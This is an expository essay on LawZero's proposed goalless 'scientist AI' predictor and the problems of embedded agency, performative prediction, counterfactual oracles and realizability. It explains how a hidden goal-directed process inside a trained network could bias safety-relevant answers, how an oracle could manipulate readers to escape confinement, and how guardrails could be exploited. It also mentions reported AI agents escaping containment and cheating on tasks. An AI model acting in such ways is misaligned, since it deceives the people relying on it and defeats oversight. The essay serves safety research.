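# Whether a scientist AI can place itself outside the world it models

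## What a scientist AI is and why its own place in the world is a problem

A scientist AI is a proposed type of artificial intelligence that answers questions about the world with probabilities and pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the original design. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system. Philanthropic backers provided $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) has since announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

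The designers have three uses in mind. Scientists could use the system to weigh hypotheses and plan experiments. AI companies could use it to check the actions of less trustworthy AI systems before those actions take effect. Researchers could also use it to build smarter AI more safely. In each case, the system would operate in a world full of other AI. The system is also part of that world, as are the chips it runs on, the people who read its answers, and what they do next. A designer can include the system in its own model of the world or leave it out, but both choices have drawbacks.

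Most of the design is still theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formal account, but it only lists requirements for the step that prepares the training data and doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

### What goes in and what comes out

LawZero starts from two kinds of records. A factual record states something that somebody measured, computed or proved, such as the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024. Everything else is entered as a communication act, a note that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. In one example from the 2026 paper, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record the true fact that the society wrote this, and the system would have to work out from all the other evidence whether the claim itself is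 true. An ordinary language model, in its first stage of training, learns from the same sentence only which words tend to follow which.

From these records the system is supposed to learn a world model, meaning a weighted set of causal theories that explain the data. For rain, one theory might tie January weather in Montreal to the temperature of the Atlantic and another to the path of the jet stream. The weights follow Bayes' rule:

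$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{theory})$$

The last factor is the prior, the weight a theory has before any data arrive. In this design, the prior favours short theories. Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior distribution, which the 2026 paper writes as $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ recorded observations.

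An ideal reasoner answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, using those weights. Suppose the Atlantic theory has weight 0.75 and implies a 4% chance of rain, while the jet-stream theory has weight 0.25 and implies 8%. The answer is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.05, or a 5% chance of rain. Averaging matters for safety. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will hurt people, the average still includes that risk, whereas a system that relied on a single theory might choose the wrong one and miss it.

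No computer can carry out this average over every possible theory, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, the Predictor or $Q$, to approximate it. The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of $P_n(y \mid x)$. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, sits between the Predictor and the user and controls which queries are made and which answers are released. The scaffold includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of a named harm. The released prediction, $\widetilde{Q}$, can differ from $Q$'s original estimate.

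Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in a limited sense. The prior, the class of models and the data determine what it should answer, regardless of what outcome anyone prefers. Its answers can still be wrong, because the data may be thin, the prior may be bad, and $Q$ only approximates the posterior.

### Why no goals and no memory

An agent observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is a simple agent. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and they argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. In their design, they keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to reporting a probability, and try to eliminate the goals.

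They worry about AI systems having goals that nobody chose. Language models learn from text written by people, who want things, and further training rewards the models for answers that please. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

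A system that only predicts could go wrong in a related way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. The player could make the forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. LawZero's answer is a rule called consequence-invariance, which says that training must never favour a Predictor for the effects its released answers would have. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, and nobody chooses among versions of $Q$ based on how events turned out after release.

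The ban on memory has a similar motive. According to the 2025 account, pursuing a goal requires a lasting internal state that keeps track of it, and such a state would also let a system build up a picture of its own situation. So each question goes to a fresh copy of the Predictor, and the same question gets the same answer whatever earlier users asked. The designers acknowledge that the wording of a question can still contain clues about where the system is and who is using it, and that a hidden agent could use them to work out its situation. Their first remedy is to leave any mention of the AI out of the question, which is much harder for questions about AI than for questions about rain.

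### A player outside the game and a reasoner inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. The line between Alexei and the game is a Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Such a boundary separates a system from its world, and only defined inputs and outputs cross it.

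Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, so any full account of that world has to include her. As an embedded system, she is made of the same stuff as her surroundings. She is smaller than they are, so she cannot hold a complete model of them, and there is no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin.

In its abstract description, a scientist AI resembles Alexei without the controller, since it takes in questions, puts out numbers, and has theories about something other than itself. But it is also a machine in a data centre, which puts it in Emmy's position, inside the world it models. Bengio and colleagues accept this in 2026, writing that the predictor is "itself a part of the world" and citing Demski and Garrabrant on the modelling difficulties that follow. However, Demski and Garrabrant were writing about agents that choose actions, and a predictor is not supposed to choose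 anything, so those difficulties may not all carry over.

### Rain, a bank and AI research

How much this matters depends on the question. One of LawZero's own examples is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The system's answer won't affect the weather, so a forecaster can use Alexei's picture here with no significant loss.

Suppose the scaffold is asked whether a particular bank will fail before the end of the month. The bank is fairly sound, and an unpublished forecast would put the chance at 3%. If the scaffold publishes 40% instead, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that would have survived. This is performative prediction, in which releasing a prediction changes the probability of the thing predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928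 that it made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Publishing a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. An unpublished forecast has neither effect, so economists in the 1950s separated private predictions from public ones.

The bank also shows the difference between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning means updating your beliefs on learning that something is true. If you see a long queue outside the branch, you raise your estimate that the bank is in trouble, and you also revise your beliefs about what caused the queue, perhaps bad loans from last year. An intervention, written do(·), sets something directly. If you pay fifty actors to stand outside the branch, the queue is no evidence about the loans, although it may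 still frighten depositors and start a run. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the release of a number as an intervention, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) had done for predictive models in general. Setting the published figure to 40% can change what depositors do tomorrow, but it should not change anyone's estimate of last year's loans.

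The hardest of the three questions is whether AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2028. As in the bank example, publishing a forecast might affect the outcome, here by changing budgets or laws. But the system can affect this outcome even if nobody reads its forecast. If laboratories use a scientist AI to generate and test hypotheses about AI, its work counts as AI research done by AI. If they use it as a guardrail, they may give research agents jobs they would otherwise have kept for people, or the guardrail may block so much that research slows down. Its answers to thousands of other questions also affect the outcome, so deleting this forecast would remove only one of its influences.

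### The dilemma, and what "outside" can mean

An accurate model of a world full of AI must include systems like the scientist AI itself, but the designers have a reason to leave them out. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that an estimator that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers.

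In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues suggest making predictions about an imagined world in which the scientist AI does not exist or does not affect anything else. For planning experiments, they would "model the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world", so that no proposed experiment involves tampering with the AI's own code. In a chemistry experiment, this leaves out very little that matters, since the AI's computations have no role in the reaction. But for the question about 2028, it removes one of the causes, so the answer describes a world that differs from the real one in the respect the person asking cares about.

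The problem is partly that "outside the world" can mean at least four things, and a system can be outside in one sense but inside in another.

- It can be outside the training signal. Nothing about the effects of released answers feeds back into the training run that produced the Predictor. This is what consequence-invariance demands, and it is compatible with a Predictor that gives excellent forecasts of its own influence. The 2026 design aims for this combination, with released predictions as variables in the model.
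- It can be outside the question. The user asks what share of AI research AI systems would do in 2028 if nobody ever saw the answer, or if the scientist AI had no effect at all. The system may have accurate beliefs about itself and still answer correctly, but it is answering about a supposition, and somebody has to judge how far the supposition is from the facts.
- It can be outside the model's beliefs. The theories contain no such machine, or they contain one whose answers never reach anybody. If the machine is in fact running and people are reading its output, those theories are false, and the error can spread to anything the machine affects.
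- It can be outside physics, so that no causal path leads from the computation to the rest of the world or back. Mathematicians can define a reasoner like that. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent due to Marcus Hutter, meets its environment only through fixed channels and is itself uncomputable. A Predictor that LawZero can build will run on hardware that draws power and sometimes fails, and people will read what it prints.

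## Which problems of embedded agency remain for a system that only predicts

Demski and Garrabrant sort the puzzles facing an embedded agent like Emmy into four families. Decision theory covers how such an agent should choose, and embedded world-models cover how it can represent a world too big to fit in its head. Robust delegation covers how it can trust a successor smarter than itself, and subsystem alignment covers how it can keep its own parts from working against it. They regard these as facets of one problem. They mostly don't try to link particular puzzles to particular accidents, but they worry that engineers will build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts.

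A scientist AI is supposed to choose nothing. That removes less of the list than you might expect.

### Choosing which number to release

An agent usually chooses by working out what each action would lead to and taking the one with the best result. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail for an agent that knows its own program. In their example, the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each action would yield, and takes the $5 if a proof ranks that higher. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the proved statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. By Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, an agent of this design with enough search time will find that proof and take the $5. Switching to probabilities doesn't fix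 this, because the agent has to divide zero by zero to get the expected value of an action it is certain not to take.

A pure predictor doesn't choose between actions, but the scaffold around it still has to choose which forecast users see. The chance that a bank fails, for example, depends on what the scaffold publishes. The scaffold therefore has to compare what would happen if it published 3%, 10% or nothing, although it will do only one of these. An embedded agent faces the same problem when it compares its possible actions, but here ordinary code has to make the comparison instead of the network.

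Bengio and colleagues address this problem with interventions. The scaffold requests the probability of $y$ given do($\widetilde{Q} = q$), which overrides whatever would normally set the released number, so certainty about the scaffold's own code no longer causes a division by zero. They also require the scaffold to choose among candidate numbers by explicit, audited criteria. This improves on the $5 agent because people can read the code that makes the choice.

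Interventions work less well when similar systems give similar answers. In the harm check, the intervention sets the released number for one query and leaves the rule for all other queries unchanged. But depositors will ask about the bank in many wordings, and evidence that pushes one answer to 40% will push the others close to 40% too. Holding the other answers fixed can therefore understate the effect of answering questions of this type.

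In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that treat their own behaviour as evidence about similar agents, so a copy that cooperates expects its twin to cooperate too. A reasoner that treats its choice as an independent intervention ignores that evidence and defects. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee covers a single Predictor, and they leave interacting Predictors to future work.

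Withholding an answer is also a choice. In a card game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, so she has a reason to show it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time. A scaffold that publishes reassuring forecasts about banks and withholds alarming ones makes the same mistake as an Alice who shows only low cards, because depositors will learn that silence means an alarming forecast. The scaffold would need a policy that works across all the cases, and checking each release separately won't produce one.

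### A world larger than the model

The world-model problems remain in full, because they concern belief rather than action. A network in a data centre can't track every particle, so it has to reason about things like banks, laws and laboratories, and its models at different levels may contradict each other.

A system that only predicts also can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. A large number's digits determine its prime factors, but finding those factors may take years. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would know all the consequences of its beliefs without having to compute them. Bengio and colleagues call a variable deducible from some evidence if the prior, updated on that evidence, gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and they don't assume that the Predictor can tell which variables are deducible. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation,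 and they leave it to later work to measure how far the Predictor falls short with a given amount of each.

The shortage of computation affects the weights a system gives its theories as well as its answers, and giving up goals doesn't reduce the computation needed. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, you can't tell how much credit a theory deserves for a successful prediction if working out what it predicted takes too much computation. They add that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. If a reasoner simply updates on each new proof, its probabilities can swing wildly instead of settling down.

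### What the realizability assumption buys

Realizability means that the true world is among the hypotheses that a reasoner considers. After conceding that a predictor inside the world is hard to model, Bengio and colleagues make realizability a formal requirement (Requirement 3.11). They call a causal model $W$ correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probabilities of everything:

$$P_0(\cdot \mid W) = P^*(\cdot)$$

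They argue that at least one such model must exist because their hypotheses are so general. A causal model can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a program can compute anything a mechanical procedure can, so they argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way.

Bayesian reasoning has some value even when none of the reasoner's theories is true. If a theory starts with prior weight $\pi$, the reasoner's total log loss on the observations exceeds that theory's by at most $\log(1/\pi)$. For a prior weight of 1/1,024, the bound is 10 bits over the whole run. But the bound only covers predictions of the reasoner's observations. Demski and Garrabrant note that the weights may still oscillate forever, the probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be bad.

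Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two theories, one giving heads a 75% chance and the other 25%. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first theory, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, they reach 243 to 1 when heads are five ahead, and the reasoner gives the next head a chance of almost 75%. When tails are later five ahead, it gives the next head a chance of just over 25%. Its predictions keep oscillating because it doesn't consider the theory that the coin is fair.

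A scientist AI needs the things on that list. Whether a source's claim is true is usually a hidden variable, and the guardrail's question about harm is causal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* isn't the only work in this line that depends on realizability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) contains a bound on the true probability of harm that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

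$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \sup_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta \, P(i^*)}$$

Here $i$ runs over the theories and $i^*$ is the true one. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of 1/1,024 on the true theory, dividing by the denominator is the same as multiplying the numerator by 20,480, so the bound is useful only once the data have made every theory that predicts harm very unlikely. There is no bound if the true theory has a prior of zero.

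### Whether the true world can be a hypothesis when the Predictor is in it

Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which no accurate model seems possible. You are drawing a map of the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see your map and deliberately build a different route, so any map you draw will be wrong.

A scientist AI involves both an ideal posterior $P_n$ and a network $Q$, but only $Q$ runs in a data centre. $Q$ is a finite program that returns numbers of fixed precision, so a causal model can include it as it could a pocket calculator. The model may be enormous, but the requirement sets no limit on length. Nothing has to fit inside itself, because $P_n$ is never stored anywhere.

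A correct model can also account for the builders. "They build east if the map shows west" is an ordinary causal mechanism with the published map as an input, so the model can include it and give a definite prediction for each map you might publish. None of those maps would be accurate, which is a problem for whoever has to publish one, but a true hypothesis still exists.

The assumption can fail if the world contains the ideal reasoner itself. Suppose the released number were exactly $P_n$'s answer, $P_n$ were certain of this, and some statement were true if and only if its released probability was below one half. An answer below one half would make the statement certainly true, so the answer should have been 1, while an answer of one half or more would make it certainly false, so the answer should have been 0. In LawZero's accuracy argument, $Q$ approaches $P_n$ during training, which brings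 it closer to this case. A real network never matches $P_n$ exactly, and randomness in training leaves some doubt about its output. If there is an even chance that the released number falls just below one half, 50% is a coherent belief about the statement.

Game theorists had already met the harder version of this problem. A player who learns about opponents by Bayesian updating needs a grain of truth, meaning some prior weight on the strategies they actually use. Those opponents may be ideal reasoners who are modelling the player in turn, and several impossibility results limit how rich a set of strategies can be while still containing everyone's best responses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the optimal strategies of Bayesian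 players who hold any reasonable prior over the set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right values, but there is no way to tell from the program when they are close.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. If one of the hypotheses describes the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that such a hypothesis is included.

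So realizability can hold even when the world contains an ideal reasoner, but this requires a richer set of hypotheses than ordinary programs, and the Church–Turing thesis doesn't provide one. LawZero doesn't need that richer set as long as the world contains only real machines, including $Q$.

The existence of a correct model is a weak guarantee, though. A model's prior probability halves with every extra bit in its description. A model that spells out a trillion-parameter network weight by weight needs at least a trillion bits, so the loss bound above would allow a trillion bits of error before the posterior had to favor that model. A model that describes the training code and refers to the training records would be much shorter, but getting a prediction from it would require rerunning the training, which is too much computation for $Q$ to do for every question. In practice, $Q$ would have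 to rely on rougher theories of itself, and Requirement 3.11 puts no limit on how wrong those are.

### A universal predictor that misses an easy pattern

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. An obvious fix is to have it predict its actions and observations together, as one sequence with one explanation. People had generally assumed that this approach, called joint AIXI, would fail, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) was the first paper to analyse it in detail.

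Wyeth and Hutter start from an earlier theorem about the sequence predictor that joint AIXI relies on, which is a weighted mixture of all the sequence models that a program can approximate from below. For some infinite string of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00, the predictor's probability for the copied bit never settles at 1. They extend this result to an environment that returns each action to the agent as its next observation. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole sequence of true observations falls to zero, which doesn't happen with standard AIXI's model.

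They leave open how much this matters for joint AIXI, because they assume that an adversary picks the actions and don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. Their partial fix is to rescale the mixture's probabilities, which can add up to less than one because some programs never produce a next symbol. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, even against adversarial actions. For environments that involve chance, the question is open, but they think a similar result is unlikely.

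The theorem about copied bits doesn't depend on having actions, but it requires the copied bits to form an uncomputable sequence. Joint AIXI can't rule that out, because its own choices are harder to compute than anything in its set of hypotheses. A Predictor and its scaffold are ordinary programs, and LawZero's posterior is an ordinary probability distribution that adds up to one, so the proof doesn't extend to a scientist AI. A milder version of the failure might still occur if the Predictor has to forecast AI systems that would take too much computation to simulate, and the theorems don't settle whether it does.

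### Relying on the Predictor, and training it

Delegation remains a problem for a predictor because people delegate their judgment to it, even though it doesn't delegate work itself. Suppose a scaffold gets harm estimates for 1,000 experimental plans and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If every plan has a true risk of 2% and the estimates range from 0.5% to 3.5%, the chosen plan will have an estimated risk of 0.5% but a true risk of 2%. Demski and Garrabrant note that a proper Bayesian estimate removes this bias by pulling extreme readings back towards typical values, but that trusting such an estimate only makes sense if realizability holds. They worry more about proposals that somebody has optimised to look good to one particular prior. A guardrail that checks an untrusted AI agent's plans could face such proposals routinely.

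The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to people. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say they can work with an imperfect one because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system, not what the Predictor learns.

Delegation gets harder if researchers use a scientist AI to help build smarter AI, as its designers hope. The researchers would then want it to judge a successor whose reasoning it can't reproduce. Standard Bayesian theory helps little with this because it assumes a reasoner that already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

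The last family of problems, subsystem alignment, arises because training searches a vast space of networks, some of which may pursue goals of their own. Testing can't fully rule this out. Demski and Garrabrant imagine checking that a program only ever prints 1. Among the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for that 0 grows faster with length than any computable function, so in the worst case even a long run of 1s is little assurance that no 0 will follow. The problem remains for a system that only predicts, because the search happens during training. Bengio and colleagues accept that a goal-directed process in $Q$'s weights could give coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety, and they rely on their training rules to make that improbable.

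| Problem | Status for a pure predictor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing possible actions | Gone from the Predictor, back in the scaffold | Code still has to choose which number to release |
| Similar systems giving similar answers | Remains once answers go out | An intervention on one answer holds the others fixed |
| A world larger than the model | Remains | It limits belief as much as action |
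| Cost of deduction | Remains | Known premises can settle facts that take years to compute |
| True world among the hypotheses | Possible, but a weak guarantee | $Q$ is an ordinary program, but an exact model of it is very long or very slow to run |
| Joint AIXI's missed pattern | Doesn't carry over as proved | It needs an uncomputable sequence |
| Trusting a more capable system | Returns with users and successors | People act on estimates that they can't check |
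| A goal-directed process inside the system | Remains possible | Training is a search through many networks |

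## Leaving the system out by a counterfactual question or by a false belief

A designer can avoid much of the work of modelling the Predictor's own influence by having it answer as though it had none. There are three ways to try this. The user can ask about an imagined world in which the answer has no effect. The designer can make the Predictor believe, falsely, that its answers have no effect in the actual world. Or the Predictor can have a world model that treats AI systems like any other objects and marks none of them as "me".

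### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

In their 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues put the counterfactual into the question. If a user asks how likely a bank is to fail this month, the scaffold adds a sentence to the context saying that somebody deletes the answer as soon as the Predictor produces it. The Predictor returns the probability of failure in that imagined world, and the scaffold shows it to the real user. Depositors in the imagined world never see the forecast, so it can't cause a bank run there, and the Predictor doesn't have to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. When a question has to mention the AI itself, Bengio and colleagues would similarly state that the AI is disconnected from its surroundings.

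The Predictor can take the added sentence in two ways, and the results may be far apart. Suppose that a power outage hits a city on 0.5% of days. During an outage every answer goes unread, and on other days 0.5% of answers go unread for dull reasons, such as a user closing the browser too soon. If the Predictor conditions on the news that its answer went unread, it has to revise its beliefs about why:

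$$P(\text{outage} \mid \text{unread}) = \frac{0.005 \times 1}{0.005 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 0.005} \approx 0.50$$

If it treats the deletion as an intervention, the deletion is no evidence about the power supply, and the chance of an outage stays at 0.5%. If the question is whether the trains will run late, which happens on 90% of outage days and 10% of other days, conditioning gives 50% and intervening gives 10.4%. The user almost certainly wanted the 10.4%.

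The 2025 paper has no equations and doesn't specify which calculation to use. Calling these questions counterfactual suggests an intervention, but the paper puts the premise in the query's context, and a Bayesian reasoner normally conditions on the context. The 2026 design specifies an intervention.

Conditioning can also lead to stranger conclusions than a power cut. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses telling a powerful predictor that people ignore its output. Because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, it may conclude that the most likely explanation is a deceptive AI having already taken over, and its answer will then describe that world. The paper assumes a predictor that can condition only on observations, such as the text of a news page, whereas LawZero's Predictor accepts statements of fact. But the fact that nobody read an answer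 is also evidence about why nobody read it, so LawZero's Predictor has the same problem unless it intervenes on that fact instead of conditioning on it.

### When the premise contradicts the data

Bengio and colleagues point out a further danger in their own method. A conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)}$$

Suppose the dataset records as fact that a ministry changed its budget after reading one of the system's forecasts. A context saying that the system has never influenced anyone then has probability zero, and so does that context combined with any statement $y$. The probability of $y$ given the context is therefore zero divided by zero. Any number $q$ satisfies $q \times 0 = 0$, so no answer counts as wrong under the training objective. This is similar to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

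They worry mainly about safety. If every number fits equally well, a hidden goal-directed process in the network could pick whichever number moves users toward its goal, without being penalised in training. This would happen on exactly the questions where the designers thought they had removed the system's influence.

Under one proposal, the guardrail would reject any question whose premise is impossible. It could also reject questions whose premise falls below some small probability, because dividing by a tiny probability makes the calculation unstable and easier to exploit. As a further check, a second copy of the system would judge whether showing the first copy's answer to people could cause harm, but it could not change the answer.

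If the system succeeds, more people will rely on its answers, and any given answer will be less likely to go unread. A strict minimum on the premise's probability would then eventually block the counterfactual questions it was meant to make safe. Interventions avoid this problem because they don't divide by the probability of the premise.

Intervening on tomorrow's forecast is fairly simple, since nothing in today's data contradicts it. Asking what the world would be like if the system had never existed is harder, because the system's past effects are already in the data. The Predictor would have to infer the background conditions from what happened, remove the system from its causal model, and run history forward again. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model aware of itself might treat its own existence as a fixed fact, so every alternative history it generates would still lead to its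 creation.

### Deleting some answers for real

The imagined deletion can also be made real some of the time. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about such a system: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises a reward, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to let it out of its confinement. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

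1. A user asks for something that can be measured later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes down an answer $o$.
2. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, an erasure happens instead. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value $F$ and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

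The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle does best by answering $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because an answer that has readers earns no reward.

Random erasure also solves the outage problem. If the random device doesn't depend on the power grid, learning that it erased an answer leaves the chance of an outage at 0.5%, and conditioning gives the same result as intervening. Because erasures really happen, the premise is possible, and there are real cases to check the predictions against.

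Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed base profit between 0 and 25, which it earned if the forecast was erased before anyone saw it. If people saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the published ones. Once it had learned the base profits, companies earned 1.3 times its published forecasts, so a company with a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. More training would not have helped, because the network was correctly predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

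The method only works if people handle erasures properly. To learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test it after an erasure. Nobody can ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would probably ask again in different words, since they want the answer. They also note that learning only from erasures is slow and expensive.

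*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the same design with two versions of the world, an actual one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which they don't. Only the counterfactual version affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model that the machine uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. But without real erasures, there are no real cases that could reveal a bad estimate.

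LawZero's Predictor gets no reward of this kind, and under the 2026 rules the outcomes of its forecasts can enter only as records in a later dataset. Its scaffold could still delete a small random share of answers, and a question could then include the premise that its own answer was among those randomly deleted.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend a similar premise for predictors like language models. People would commit to ignoring the output whenever a quantum random number generator produced a certain number, and the predictor would condition on that number coming up. The premise would not be very strange, since people really would have made the commitment. But the predictor might treat the number as evidence that somebody had rigged the generator. Choosing a rarer number wastes fewer answers but makes its appearance stronger evidence of rigging. Suppose the predictor initially assigns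 a 1 in 10,000 chance that the generator has been rigged to produce the number for this answer. If the number normally comes up 1 time in 100, its appearance raises the chance of rigging to only about 1%. If it normally comes up one time in a million, the chance rises to 99%.

They are generally pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the output. Even if nobody reads this predictor's answer, other AI systems may predict what it would have been, and people may read those predictions. They think it's probably necessary to condition on a world with no powerful AI at all, which wouldn't help somebody asking about the future of AI.

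### Making the system believe that nobody reads its answers

A counterfactual question doesn't stop a system with goals from pursuing them. Hudson and Treutlein compare such a system to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick an answer to impress friends. Likewise, a system that knows people will read its answer could choose what it says about an imagined world in order to influence the real one.

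They therefore prefer a "lobotomized" oracle, which doesn't know it exists, although they think it would be much harder to build than one that answers counterfactual questions. A designer could try to create the false belief through the data, by removing every record of the system and its readers, or through the prior, by giving no weight to theories in which anybody reads the answers. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that censoring the data would be easy, because a system might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". A designer could instead find the self-knowledge inside a trained network and remove it, but this would take strong interpretability tools and might hurt performance.

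If the method did work, the system would also be wrong about things other than itself. Suppose the scaffold publishes an alarming forecast about a bank, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the next training dataset includes the run. Before the run, the chance that the bank had hidden bad loans was 3%. A bank with bad loans has a 90% chance of a run. A bank without them has a 50% chance if depositors have read an alarming forecast and 1% otherwise.

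A system that knows depositors read the forecast has a good explanation for the run, so it raises its estimate of bad loans only to about 5%. A system that believes nobody read the forecast has to explain the run in some other way, so its estimate rises to about 74%. It will also be too suspicious of the bank's auditor, of the property developers who borrowed from the bank, and of other banks that lent to them. Nobody asked it a counterfactual question, so these mistakes affect its answers about the actual world.

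If the system starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against anyone reading its answers, three such runs at unrelated banks are enough to turn the odds in favor of readers, since each run is about 14 times as likely if people do read the answers. The system then becomes accurate again, but the designer loses the intended protection. If the prior probability of readers is exactly zero, no evidence can correct it. A zero prior would also break LawZero's requirement that the true world be among the system's hypotheses.

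Hubinger and colleagues note that a model should be able to predict a counterfactual whether or not it believes it is in one. The reason to give it a false belief is therefore to remove its motive to manipulate people. LawZero tries to remove that motive through training, so it doesn't need to make the Predictor wrong about the world.

### A world model with no "me"

Steve Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposes a system that could know a great deal about AI, including the machine it runs on, without knowing that it is that machine. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that the supercomputer hosts an AI project, but it would never conclude that the project is "me", because its world model has no such concept. Byrnes argues that a system cannot get a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information.

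Ordinary interface code would query the system. To find a cure for cancer, the code would search the world model for the most probable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. The program would then write the scenario to disk for people to read, and stop. Byrnes argues that such a system wouldn't deceive people or try to preserve itself, since it wouldn't know that it is a calculation running on a physical machine.

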